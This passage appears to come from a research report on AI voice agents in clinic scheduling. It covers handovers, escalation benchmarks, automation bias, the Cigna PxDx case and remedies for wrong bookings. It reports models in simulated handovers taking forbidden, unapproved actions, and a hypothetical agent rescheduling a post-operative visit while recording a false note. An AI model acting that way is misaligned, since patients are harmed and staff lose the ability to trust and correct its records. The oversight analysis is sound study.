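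Summaries can also keep a fact but weaken it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this in handovers between language models doing simulated office work. One model noticed that an action needed an approval nobody had given. The experimenters then varied the handover to a second model, which had to choose what to do. When the handover stated the requirement directly, the second model never took the forbidden action. When the requirement had passed through several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handovers had lost or weakened it, and the second model took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. That rate was higher, at 60.8%, when handovers deferred ownership of the problem.

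Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged handovers by adding four facts: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they added the other three facts but not the instruction to stop, the rate was 7.0%.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a receptionist would make a mistake. The experimenters told the second model to treat the handover as authoritative and to act despite mere caveats, while a receptionist can be suspicious or look something up. The fix is still easy to copy. A handover can replace "post-operative patient", a fact that a scheduler may overlook, with "do not confirm 14 April until a clinician agrees", an instruction that specifies who can lift it.

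The format of the briefing affects how much survives. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had language models take over 739 simulated tasks that another model had started. They scored each task against a fixed list of requirements, such as respecting the user's earlier choices and not repeating a completed operation. With different kinds of context, GPT-5.4, the strongest model in this part of the test, met every requirement in the following shares of tasks:

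| Context given to GPT-5.4 | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured record of facts, commitments, actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied directly | 85.3% |

The first three had the same length limit. It cut off the ends of some prose summaries, but the structured record still scored higher on average in conversation and tool-use tasks where the summary was complete. The all-or-nothing scoring understates the models' performance, because GPT-5.4 met between 87% and 95% of individual requirements with every input other than the correct state.

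The large gap between the last two rows matters for a clinic because a receiver with the full history still has to work out where things stand, and a scheduler with a patient on the line has no time to read a transcript. It makes more sense to give the scheduler a short structured record drawn from the calendar, with a link to the recording for checking. A receiver can still fail to use the record. In 2 of 114 runs where a structured record plainly showed that an address update was complete, the receiving model repeated the update.

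Passing on context seems to save time more reliably than it improves results. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tested coding agents that took over interrupted work. Notes from the previous agent cut the median number of steps by 20–46%, and a raw record of its work cut them by 57–59%, but the gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. Warm transfers might likewise shorten a clinic's calls without making the outcomes much more accurate.

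In all of these experiments, software receives the handoff. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce, three commercial products that hand customers to people. Each passes on the conversation history or can add a summary, but the paper finds no evidence in their documentation that the receiving person understands the situation. The claim by Taylor and colleagues that an AI summary leaves the receiving agent "fully briefed" therefore needs a test in which the summary is sometimes wrong.

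### Lessons from handover between clinicians

Hospitals have better evidence on handovers between people. I-PASS is a routine for doctors changing shift. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared 10,740 admissions before and after junior doctors on the children's wards of nine hospitals adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no comparison hospitals, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The programme also included training and observation,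 so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the read-back.

These results support a fixed structure and a check by the receiver, but they cannot show that either would work when software hands over to a receptionist. An outgoing doctor has usually seen the patient, can admit doubt and can answer a colleague's questions. A voice agent that has misunderstood a call will answer follow-up questions based on the same misunderstanding. It will also confirm its own error if the receptionist reads the summary back to it, so in a warm transfer the receptionist has to read the summary back to the patient.

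### Whether agents recognise when to hand over

The best-known tests of customer-service agents were not designed to assess transfers to staff. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated airline and retail customers and scored agents by whether the database ended in the right state. An agent can therefore pass some tasks by changing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. When a customer needs a person, leaving the database unchanged may be correct, but the agent still needs to transfer the customer.

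A later version, τ²-bench, made the conversations harder by adding telecoms tasks in which the customer also has tools to operate. Success fell by 18–25 percentage points when agents had to guide the customer instead of acting alone, as *DuplexWorld* (2026) recounts. Ray and colleagues then moved the tests to voice. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the τ²-bench airline agent's tools, which include a command for transferring a customer to a human. Issuing that command correctly and at the right moment only starts the transfer, and everything the person needs still has to follow.

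*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, stops at the same point. Its simulated caller hangs up once the agent announces the transfer, and has instructions not to speak to the live agent. PatientAgentBench, a healthcare benchmark by Vatanparvar and colleagues, gives its agents 15 tools, including one that messages the patient's doctor and another that joins a queue for a virtual visit, but none that passes the conversation to a scheduler.

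Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the handover decision more directly in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 400 short healthcare scenarios, including a message about a post-operative wound, and asked five models to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a human. Some scenarios left out a key fact, contained a contradiction, or introduced a warning sign only after the request.

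Although the prompt described missed escalations as more harmful than unnecessary ones, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. The best model got 97% of the plain scenarios right but only 78% of those with a contradiction. Another model asked a clarifying question in 70% of the cases where it should have escalated to a person, so a patient might keep being asked for details instead of reaching staff.

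These were small models, with at most 9.7 billion parameters, and one author decided the correct answers, which no clinician confirmed. The results show how small models fail but are little guide to how often current frontier models would. The strongest models Vatanparvar and colleagues tested did much better on triage but did not pass every case.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adding simple rules that searched the text for contradictions, missing facts and danger signs. Missed escalations fell to 12–24%, but 7–17% of the other cases were escalated unnecessarily. The rules also depended heavily on wording. In a separate test, they caught all 30 trigger phrases but none of the paraphrases, and one rule for a numb arm fired on "pharmacy, lot number". A clinic that relies on "my appointment is wrong" as its trigger phrase could similarly miss a patient who says, "That's not the day I had written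 down."

### What happens after a person takes over

Even a well-timed trigger helps only if the person who takes over can repair the situation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a field experiment that studied this in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent on routine chats and took over when necessary, while the others handled every chat themselves.

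People took over 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent started. Wang and colleagues sorted these chats by the reason for the takeover and compared them with similar chats that people had handled throughout:

| Reason for takeover | Chat length | Repeat contact within seven days | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond its ability | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
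| Software detected frustration or doubt | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

The frustrated customers usually reached a person late in the chat. Workers then replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought these chats could not be fixed.

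The random assignment cannot show whether that explanation is right, because it determined only which workers used the AI agent, and the reasons for takeover emerged during the chats. The comparison chats were matched on features such as topic and time of day but not on customer anger, and angry customers would probably have given low ratings anyway. The result still supports transferring a patient at the first request rather than after several failed exchanges. A tired or discouraged receptionist matters more in healthcare than in online shopping, because an upset caller may also be ill.

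### When a transfer is worth its cost

A clinic cannot send every call to staff, so it needs a threshold. The software should transfer a call when the expected harm from carrying on exceeds the cost of involving a person:

chance of error × harm if wrong > cost of staff time + cost of the patient's wait

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the same comparison as a confidence threshold. The software should hand over when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error).

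Suppose a transfer takes six minutes of staff time, worth $3, and four and a half minutes of the patient's time, worth $1.50, for a total cost of $4.50. If moving a routine check-up to the wrong day does $30 of harm, the software should transfer the patient when the chance of error exceeds 15%. If wrongly delaying a post-operative visit does $900 of expected harm, the threshold is 0.5%. The dollar figures are invented, but any plausible values will give the two appointments very different thresholds.

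CareConnect, the prototype described earlier, failed 15 of 130 tests of changing appointments, or 11.5% (*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*). At that error rate, it could keep rescheduling routine check-ups, but staff should handle every change to a post-operative visit. The rate probably overstates the danger, because a failed test may not lead to a wrong booking. Across all the tests, CareConnect most often failed because it couldn't find an alternative when the user's demands conflicted.

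An average error rate is also a crude guide to the chance of error on a single call. Ideally the software would estimate that chance each time, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models do this badly. They tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the model and task conditions. The accuracy at which they handed over also varied widely. GPT-5-mini handed over half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, handed over half the time when its accuracy was 91%. If a clinic's vendor swaps one model for another, the number of transfers could rise or fall sharply even if no settings change.

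Models make better decisions when given the penalty for an error. In a test where an error carried four times the penalty of a handover, stating these penalties and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. The model had also received an estimate of how accurate its prediction was likely to be, which a voice agent on a live call would not normally have.

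In the hypothetical case, the agent's estimated chance of being wrong that the patient wanted a new date was close to zero, so no confidence threshold would have stopped it. The clinic also needs a rule that does not depend on confidence, such as sending staff any change that would delay a post-operative visit by more than three days. The rule uses the visit type and the two dates from the calendar, so it works however the patient phrases the question.

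The formula also assumes that the staff member who takes the call corrects any error the software has made. If staff catch only half of these errors because they trust the software's summaries, each transfer prevents half as much harm, and the threshold for the post-operative visit rises from 0.5% to 1%. A bad briefing therefore makes transfers look less worthwhile, but improving the briefing is more sensible than transferring fewer patients, which would leave more errors uncorrected.

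Assort Health advises clinics to "treat every warm handoff as a protocol gap to close". This makes sense when callers reach staff because nobody gave the software a simple rule, such as which doctor sees children. It is poor advice for calls where a mistake would be serious, and the company insists that emergencies and complex clinical conversations go to a person. If managers reward fewer transfers, they will discourage the necessary ones as well as the avoidable ones.

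### How many staff a promise of transfer requires

Taylor and colleagues estimate that 40–50% of calls to health systems will still need a person in the near term. If a clinic receives 450 calls spread evenly over a ten-hour day and half of them need a transfer, staff will take 22.5 transfers an hour. At six minutes each, these create 135 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 2.25 people constantly busy.

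Three people might seem sufficient, but calls arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, estimates the resulting queue. With a workload *a* of 2.25 and *c* members of staff:

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

chance of having to wait = T ÷ (S + T)

mean wait = chance of having to wait × minutes per call ÷ (c − a)

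For three staff, S is 5.78 and T is 7.59, so 57% of callers have to wait. The mean wait is 0.57 × 6 ÷ 0.75, or about 4.5 minutes, counting those who get through at once. The same calculation for other staffing levels gives:

| Staff taking transfers | Callers who wait | Mean wait | Callers who wait over 5 minutes | Mean wait if each call takes 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Everyone, eventually | Grows all day | Nearly everyone, eventually | Grows all day |
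| 3 | 57% | 4.5 minutes | 30% | 14.4 minutes |
| 4 | 24% | 0.8 minutes | 6% | 1.9 minutes |
| 5 | 9% | 0.2 minutes | 1% | 0.5 minutes |

Two staff can handle only 20 transfers an hour, so the clinic falls 2.5 patients further behind every hour and ends the day with about 25 still waiting. Three can keep up, but almost a third of patients wait more than five minutes. With four, most patients get through immediately.

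The last column shows that if patients spend an extra minute repeating their details after a cold transfer, the mean wait with three staff rises from 4.5 to 14.4 minutes. A good briefing could therefore shorten the queue for everyone, but a scheduler who skips the check with the patient to save that minute may cause a second call.

At the values used for the threshold, each hour of the fourth person's time costs the clinic $30 and saves patients a combined 84 minutes of waiting, worth $28. That is close to break-even before counting callers who hang up or appointments the clinic rescues. The four staff would be busy with transfers only 56% of the time, so they could handle written requests between calls, provided they can drop that work when the phone rings.

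Erlang C assumes that calls arrive at a steady average rate and that nobody hangs up, so the waits it predicts are only a starting point. Callers who hang up shorten the queue for everyone else, which can make an understaffed clinic look better than it is. But if transfers rise from 22.5 to 30 an hour during the morning rush, they take up all the time of three staff, and the queue keeps growing until the rush ends. The clinic also has to cover breaks and sickness, so it needs more than four people on the rota to keep four on the phones.

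At this volume, a clinic that promises live transfer should have four trained people available throughout its opening hours and more at the busiest times. They need permission to change the appointments patients ring about. A clinic that can spare only two people should promise live transfer only for urgent calls and disputed changes, and offer everyone else a callback at a time it can keep to.

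## Staff override: when a person can really stop or replace the system's choice

A scheduler who takes the patient's call can help only if the software lets them act on what they hear. In an *override*, a member of staff stops, refuses or replaces the system's choice. This can happen before a change takes effect, soon afterwards, or once other people have begun to rely on the change, and the later it happens, the less it can achieve.

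### Approval, veto and replacement

Under *approval*, the software proposes a change, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. In the hypothetical case, a receptionist would see a proposal at 10:05 to move the post-operative visit to 14 April, and the patient would keep the 3 March appointment until somebody accepted the change. A forgotten proposal would do no harm here, but it could if a patient with a fever had asked for an earlier visit, because the old date would stand while the request waited.

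Under a *veto*, the change goes ahead unless a person stops it within a set time. This works only if the software delays the consequences until that time has passed. With a 30-minute window, a receptionist could still have vetoed the move at 10:30, but another patient had already booked the 3 March slot at 10:25. The software would have had to keep that slot closed until 10:35. Holding a slot for half an hour does little harm when the visit is weeks away, but a same-day slot might go unused.

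*Replacement* means putting a different entry in place of a change that has already taken effect. When the patient rings back at 10:40, replacement is the only option left. The receptionist can pick a better date than 14 April, but can't offer 3 March unless the clinic opens an extra slot.

Approval protects patients best but takes the most staff time. A clinic that handles 200 appointment changes a day needs more than three hours to approve them at a minute each. At five seconds each, it needs about 17 minutes, but five seconds is too short to read a transcript. It makes more sense to require approval only for changes that a rule marks as risky, such as a delay to a post-operative visit, and to allow a veto on the rest.

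### What the receptionist needs

Suppose a receptionist looks through the morning's changes at 10:15 and sees that a post-operative visit has been moved from 3 March to 14 April. The 3 March slot will stay free for another ten minutes.

Without permission in the software to book surgical visits, the receptionist could spot the error but not correct it. The correction also has to last. If the voice agent can rebook the visit based on its earlier note, it may move the patient back to 14 April.

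The facts on the screen are a bigger problem, because the calendar and the false note both support the wrong date. The receptionist needs to see the patient's own words next to the change. The agent's high confidence score wouldn't reveal the error, but showing the patient's question about the time of the visit beside "moved to 14 April" would expose it in seconds.

Reading the transcript takes perhaps a minute, and ringing the patient takes several. A receptionist with four callers waiting may reasonably leave the check until later, and by then the slot has gone.

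The competence a receptionist needs depends on the change they want to make. A clinician should decide how long a surgical wound can wait, but restoring the visit to 3 March takes much less knowledge because the surgical team had already chosen that date. A clinic can therefore let receptionists restore a previous date freely and still require a nurse's agreement for a new one.

Finally, overriding the software must not put the receptionist at a disadvantage. A clinic may discourage overrides without forbidding them, for instance by ranking staff on how quickly they clear the list. It may also blame a receptionist when an override turns out badly but blame nobody when a receptionist accepts a bad date from the software. Accepting the date then becomes safer for the receptionist, regardless of the effect on the patient.

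### Whether a person in the loop makes the system safe

People often defend automated administration by pointing out that there is a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who can intervene in the system's decisions. For this to protect the patient, the person has to notice the error, judge it correctly, be free to act, and then act. All four have to happen, so the chances multiply:

share of errors stopped = chance of noticing × chance of judging correctly × chance of being free to act × chance of acting

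Each step's success rate covers only the errors for which every earlier step succeeded. If all four steps succeed 80% of the time, staff stop 41% of errors. If staff notice only one error in five and the other three steps succeed 95% of the time, they stop 17%. In that second case, giving staff more permission would make almost no difference.

Research on *automation bias* casts doubt on the first two steps and the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. For example, a receptionist confirms an appointment for 14 April while looking at a discharge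 letter that asks for a visit in early March. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the software raised no alert.

Omission is the more likely failure in the hypothetical case, because the agent did not flag its own change and a false note about a declined date looks just like a true one. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that text from a language model reads fluently whether or not it is correct.

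### Experiments with health workers

The experiments mostly test judgement, because the researchers showed participants the software's advice directly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone and, after each one, saw the answer of an assistant built on the language model Llama-4 Scout and the sources it cited. They rated whether those sources supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own.

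With the assistant's advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The results look worse for the 48 decisions where an override matters because the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when they saw no support in the citations, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

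These are small numbers. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. The finding is still relevant to the hypothetical receptionist, who has a false note that appears to support the wrong date. The physicians had an advantage because they committed to an answer before they saw the software's, whereas a receptionist working through a list of proposed changes sees the software's date first.

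Deferring can also do more harm than good overall. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI support in 560 assessments of whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. They reversed their own view to follow the software 67 times, and 38 of those reversals, about 7% of all assessments, turned a right answer into a wrong one. Time pressure left this rate unchanged but made the experts' estimates less accurate when they deferred. The software was not a chat-based language model, but doctors using one face a similar task of accepting or rejecting suggestions.

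*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products may be wrong less often, but users might then trust them even more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, also reports that training had a marked protective effect, but its sample was small.

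Showing the software's reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. Adding a person therefore does not guarantee a better result than the software alone.

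How easily staff can check the output seems to matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an output more when it is harder to verify. This favours putting a link to the recording, which staff can check, beside each change instead of a paragraph of software-generated justification.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the trial found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. Doctors apparently did not copy the chatbot's text. The comparison cannot show how they would have handled a wrong suggestion, but seeing patients themselves gave them a source of facts independent of the chatbot, which a receptionist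 who speaks to the patient also has.

Finally, staff have to act on a correct judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many booking screens would presumably discourage corrections in the same way if staff could accept a date with one click but had to give a reason, find another slot and ring the patient to change it.

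None of these experiments tested receptionists or bookings. A scheduling error is often simpler than a doubtful mammogram, so staff may judge it better once they notice it. But they may notice fewer errors, because nobody asks them to check each booking.

### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), then at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that policymakers should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

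The first group is easy to evade, because an agency can add a person who signs whatever the software produces. The documents in the third group suggest that oversight is meaningful when reviewers can disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. But Green finds that reviewers who are allowed to disagree tend to do so in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists even after reviewers are trained and explicitly told to check.

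He adds that the task is close to contradictory. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its bad predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. The promise of oversight also reassures the public, lets the agency adopt a system it might otherwise have had to improve or reject, and shifts blame towards frontline staff.

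Green's argument about prediction applies only partly to appointments. A receptionist can check whether a patient asked to move a visit by listening to the recording of the call or asking the patient, which may take no special skill. The argument is much stronger against software that ranks a waiting list by predicted need, because the receptionist has no recording that shows the right order. It also applies to staff who approve long lists of changes without contacting anyone.

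Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool found that staff overrode many of its errors. He also accepts that better design may help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. A clinic could do this for risky changes by showing the receptionist the patient's words and asking what the patient wants before revealing the proposed date.

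His alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. Few clinics could seek public approval for a phone system, but they could collect the evidence. A clinic could plant 50 known errors in a test calendar and count how many its receptionists catch during a normal morning. If they catch ten, the clinic should not tell patients that staff check every change.

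### PxDx and approval in name only

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, required a doctor's signature on automated denials. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum that the doctors signed without opening patients' files, citing internal documents and interviews with former Cigna officials.

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular conditions. When a claim did not match, the software sent it for denial to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who signed off on denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

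At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the same two months. According to the documents, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

If this account is right, the doctors were allowed and qualified to override PxDx but lacked the time and the facts to do so. They also received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow reviewers, but a doctor who opened files would have looked unproductive on these scorecards.

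Cigna's savings depended on denying claims without reviewing them closely. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Fully reviewing each claim would probably have cost more than denying it saved.

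Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an outside doctor read his record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Access to the record is not enough if the reviewer applies the same bad rule, as the second doctor did.

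Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said its doctors examine claims before rejecting them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company states that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Cigna also says PxDx speeds up payment for common tests and that the review happens only after patients have received care.

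Cigna also disputes the word "algorithm". Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the company told the trade outlet InsuranceNewsNet that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) repeats the denial in its formal answer to the lawsuit. PxDx does appear to be much simpler than a language model, but this makes little difference to the doctor's position, since a plain list can also leave the person who signs with nothing to decide.

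Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Some of their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected this reading. The judge held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

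At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he interpreted the plan's wording but made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. He also ruled partly for Cigna. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims because they had not answered Cigna's evidence that PxDx was not used to review their cases.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, two named patients remain in the case and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to request a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

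### What staff say about disagreeing

The union National Nurses United surveyed nurses and union members in early 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses (Advisory Board, 2024). Half of the respondents said their employers used algorithms to rate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of these, 69% said their own assessments differed from the algorithm's.

National Nurses United campaigns for an immediate pause on new AI in healthcare, so its respondents may be more critical than nurses in general. The figure still suggests that staff notice when software conflicts with what they see at the bedside, which is evidence against reading the automation bias experiments too broadly. It does not show whether the nurses could change the rating, or whether more staff came when they objected.

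The 2026 survey *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* suggests that nurses have little say when their workplaces choose and deploy AI tools. In the survey, 40% said they had no meaningful input, and only 19% believed that nurses had a real role in these decisions. Just 22% trusted the tools to support safe care, and 39% were unsure. Nurses who had no part in setting up a system are less likely to know which of its outputs they can change.

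The American Nurses Association (2026) published the conclusions of a think tank it held that April. Pennic (2026) reports in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* that the think tank named automation bias as a primary risk and affirmed that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers. Holding nurses accountable is fair only where they have the time and permission to decide.

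These surveys and statements concern nurses, and there is much less evidence from receptionists and schedulers. The senior receptionist who handled Emma's requests at Gordon House was clearly free to decide, but Emma only took messages there, so there was no automated booking to overrule.

### When the override is the mistake

Staff can also replace a good decision with a bad one. Green describes American judges who often overrode an algorithm's recommendation that defendants be released before trial. Many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Receptionists might similarly find early slots for patients they know, or for those who argue confidently, and give everyone else the date the software chose. Each decision could look like kindness, but patients who don't complain would wait longer.

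Counting overrides will not reveal this. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 proposed changes, of which 40 are wrong, and staff at each clinic override 50:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes stopped | 35 | 20 |
| Correct changes undone | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong changes missed | 5 | 20 |
| Errors after staff intervene | 20 | 50 |

Both clinics have an override rate of 5%, but staff at clinic A halve the number of errors, while staff at clinic B increase it. Clinic B's overrides might still do more good than harm if the 20 errors they stopped were delays to post-operative visits and the 30 they caused were minor inconveniences, so managers need to consider how serious the errors are as well as how many there are.

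To tell the clinics apart, somebody has to check a sample of overrides against recordings of the calls, along with a sample of the changes that staff accepted, which include the errors they missed. For each override, the system should store the software's proposal, the staff member's choice, the time and a short reason. Comparing the results across patients' ages, languages and disabilities could show whether some groups get overrides more readily than others.

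Green mentions employers that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, and he says researchers should test whether this helps. It might stop careless overrides, but it would also make correcting the software harder than accepting it, and people in the labelling experiment left more errors uncorrected when that was the case. For the receptionist with ten minutes to save the 3 March slot, waiting for a supervisor could be as bad as having no permission to override. A clinic can avoid this by letting the receptionist restore the date immediately with a one-tap reason, then reviewing the decision later that day.

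## Reversing a change to an appointment

When the patient rings back at 10:40, a scheduler can bring up the old entry for 3 March within seconds, but the patient can't have the slot back because someone else booked it at 10:25. Many calendars would reject the old entry as a clash. A calendar that accepted it would double-book the slot without notifying either patient.

*Reversal* brings back the old entry, while *restoration* brings back the patient's position. At 10:15, a reversal would probably have restored the patient's position completely because the slot was still free, but by 10:40 it couldn't. A reversal restores less as people rely on the change, including the patient, who may have read the text about 14 April and cancelled a lift to the hospital.

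The clinic can also add an extra appointment for the patient without reversing the change. Because the visit is a wound check, 4 March would probably work as well as 3 March.

### Who bears the cost of each remedy

| Remedy | What the patient gets | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent slot | A visit on or close to 3 March with somebody who can examine the wound | The clinic, which gives up a reserve slot or pays for extra time |
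| Priority by clinical need | The next suitable slot, ahead of patients who can safely wait | The patient whose visit moves later |
| Double booking | The original time, shared with the other patient | Patients later in the session, and the clinician who finishes late |
| Original waiting-time clock | The place in the queue that the patient held before | Patients who had moved up because of the error |

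An equivalent slot is the fairest remedy, because the organisation that chose the software bears the burden of the software's mistake. If the clinic has no spare time, a clinician has to decide whose visit can wait. Staff can ask the person who now holds the 3 March slot whether they would mind swapping. But that person did nothing wrong, and cancelling their visit would treat them as unfairly as the voice agent treated the first patient.

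The delay caused by double booking depends on where in the session it falls. Suppose a clinic has twelve 15-minute slots and no slack. Booking two patients into the first slot delays the patients in the other eleven by 15 minutes each, nearly three hours of waiting in total. Adding a patient after the last slot adds 15 minutes to the clinician's day but doesn't delay any other patients.

The fourth remedy, for patients on a waiting list who have no appointment date yet, is to restore the original start date of their wait. British hospitals measure waits with a "clock" that normally starts at referral, so restoring that date gives patients their old place back. The people behind them lose only what they gained from the error. The remedy uses no clinic time, but it makes the hospital's reported waits longer, so a hospital under pressure over its figures has a reason to restart the clock from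 zero instead.

General deadlines help less than any of these. NHS England's *NHS to overhaul patient communications* asks hospitals that have to reschedule at the last minute to get a new invitation to patients within 28 days. An invitation that takes four weeks to arrive could be too late for a wound check.

### Safeguards before and after the change

The simplest safeguard is *confirmation before writing*, in which the agent reads the change back before recording it. This might have caught the hypothetical error. The agent should state both dates, as in "You have a visit on 3 March. Do you want me to move it to 14 April?", because a caller who hears only "14 April, is that right?" may think the agent is answering the question about the existing visit. University Hospitals of Derby and Burton's *How we keep in touch with patients on our waiting lists* describes an extra step in which staff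 finalise the booking after an automated "Booking Bot" offers a short-notice slot and transfers patients who accept it.

A *hold* keeps a slot closed for a time. IHE, an organisation that publishes specifications for exchanging health data, defines an optional request to hold a possible appointment in *ITI 116*, which gives the person booking time to finish entering details. The server checks that the appointment is still available, according to IHE's *Hold_Appointment_Operation* (2024), and checks again at the booking step, according to its *Book_Appointment_Operation* (2024). HL7 Austria's *Austrian Appointment Scheduling (R5)* (2026) has a similar operation. All of these hold the slot the patient is moving to, but the hypothetical patient needed a hold on the slot they were leaving.

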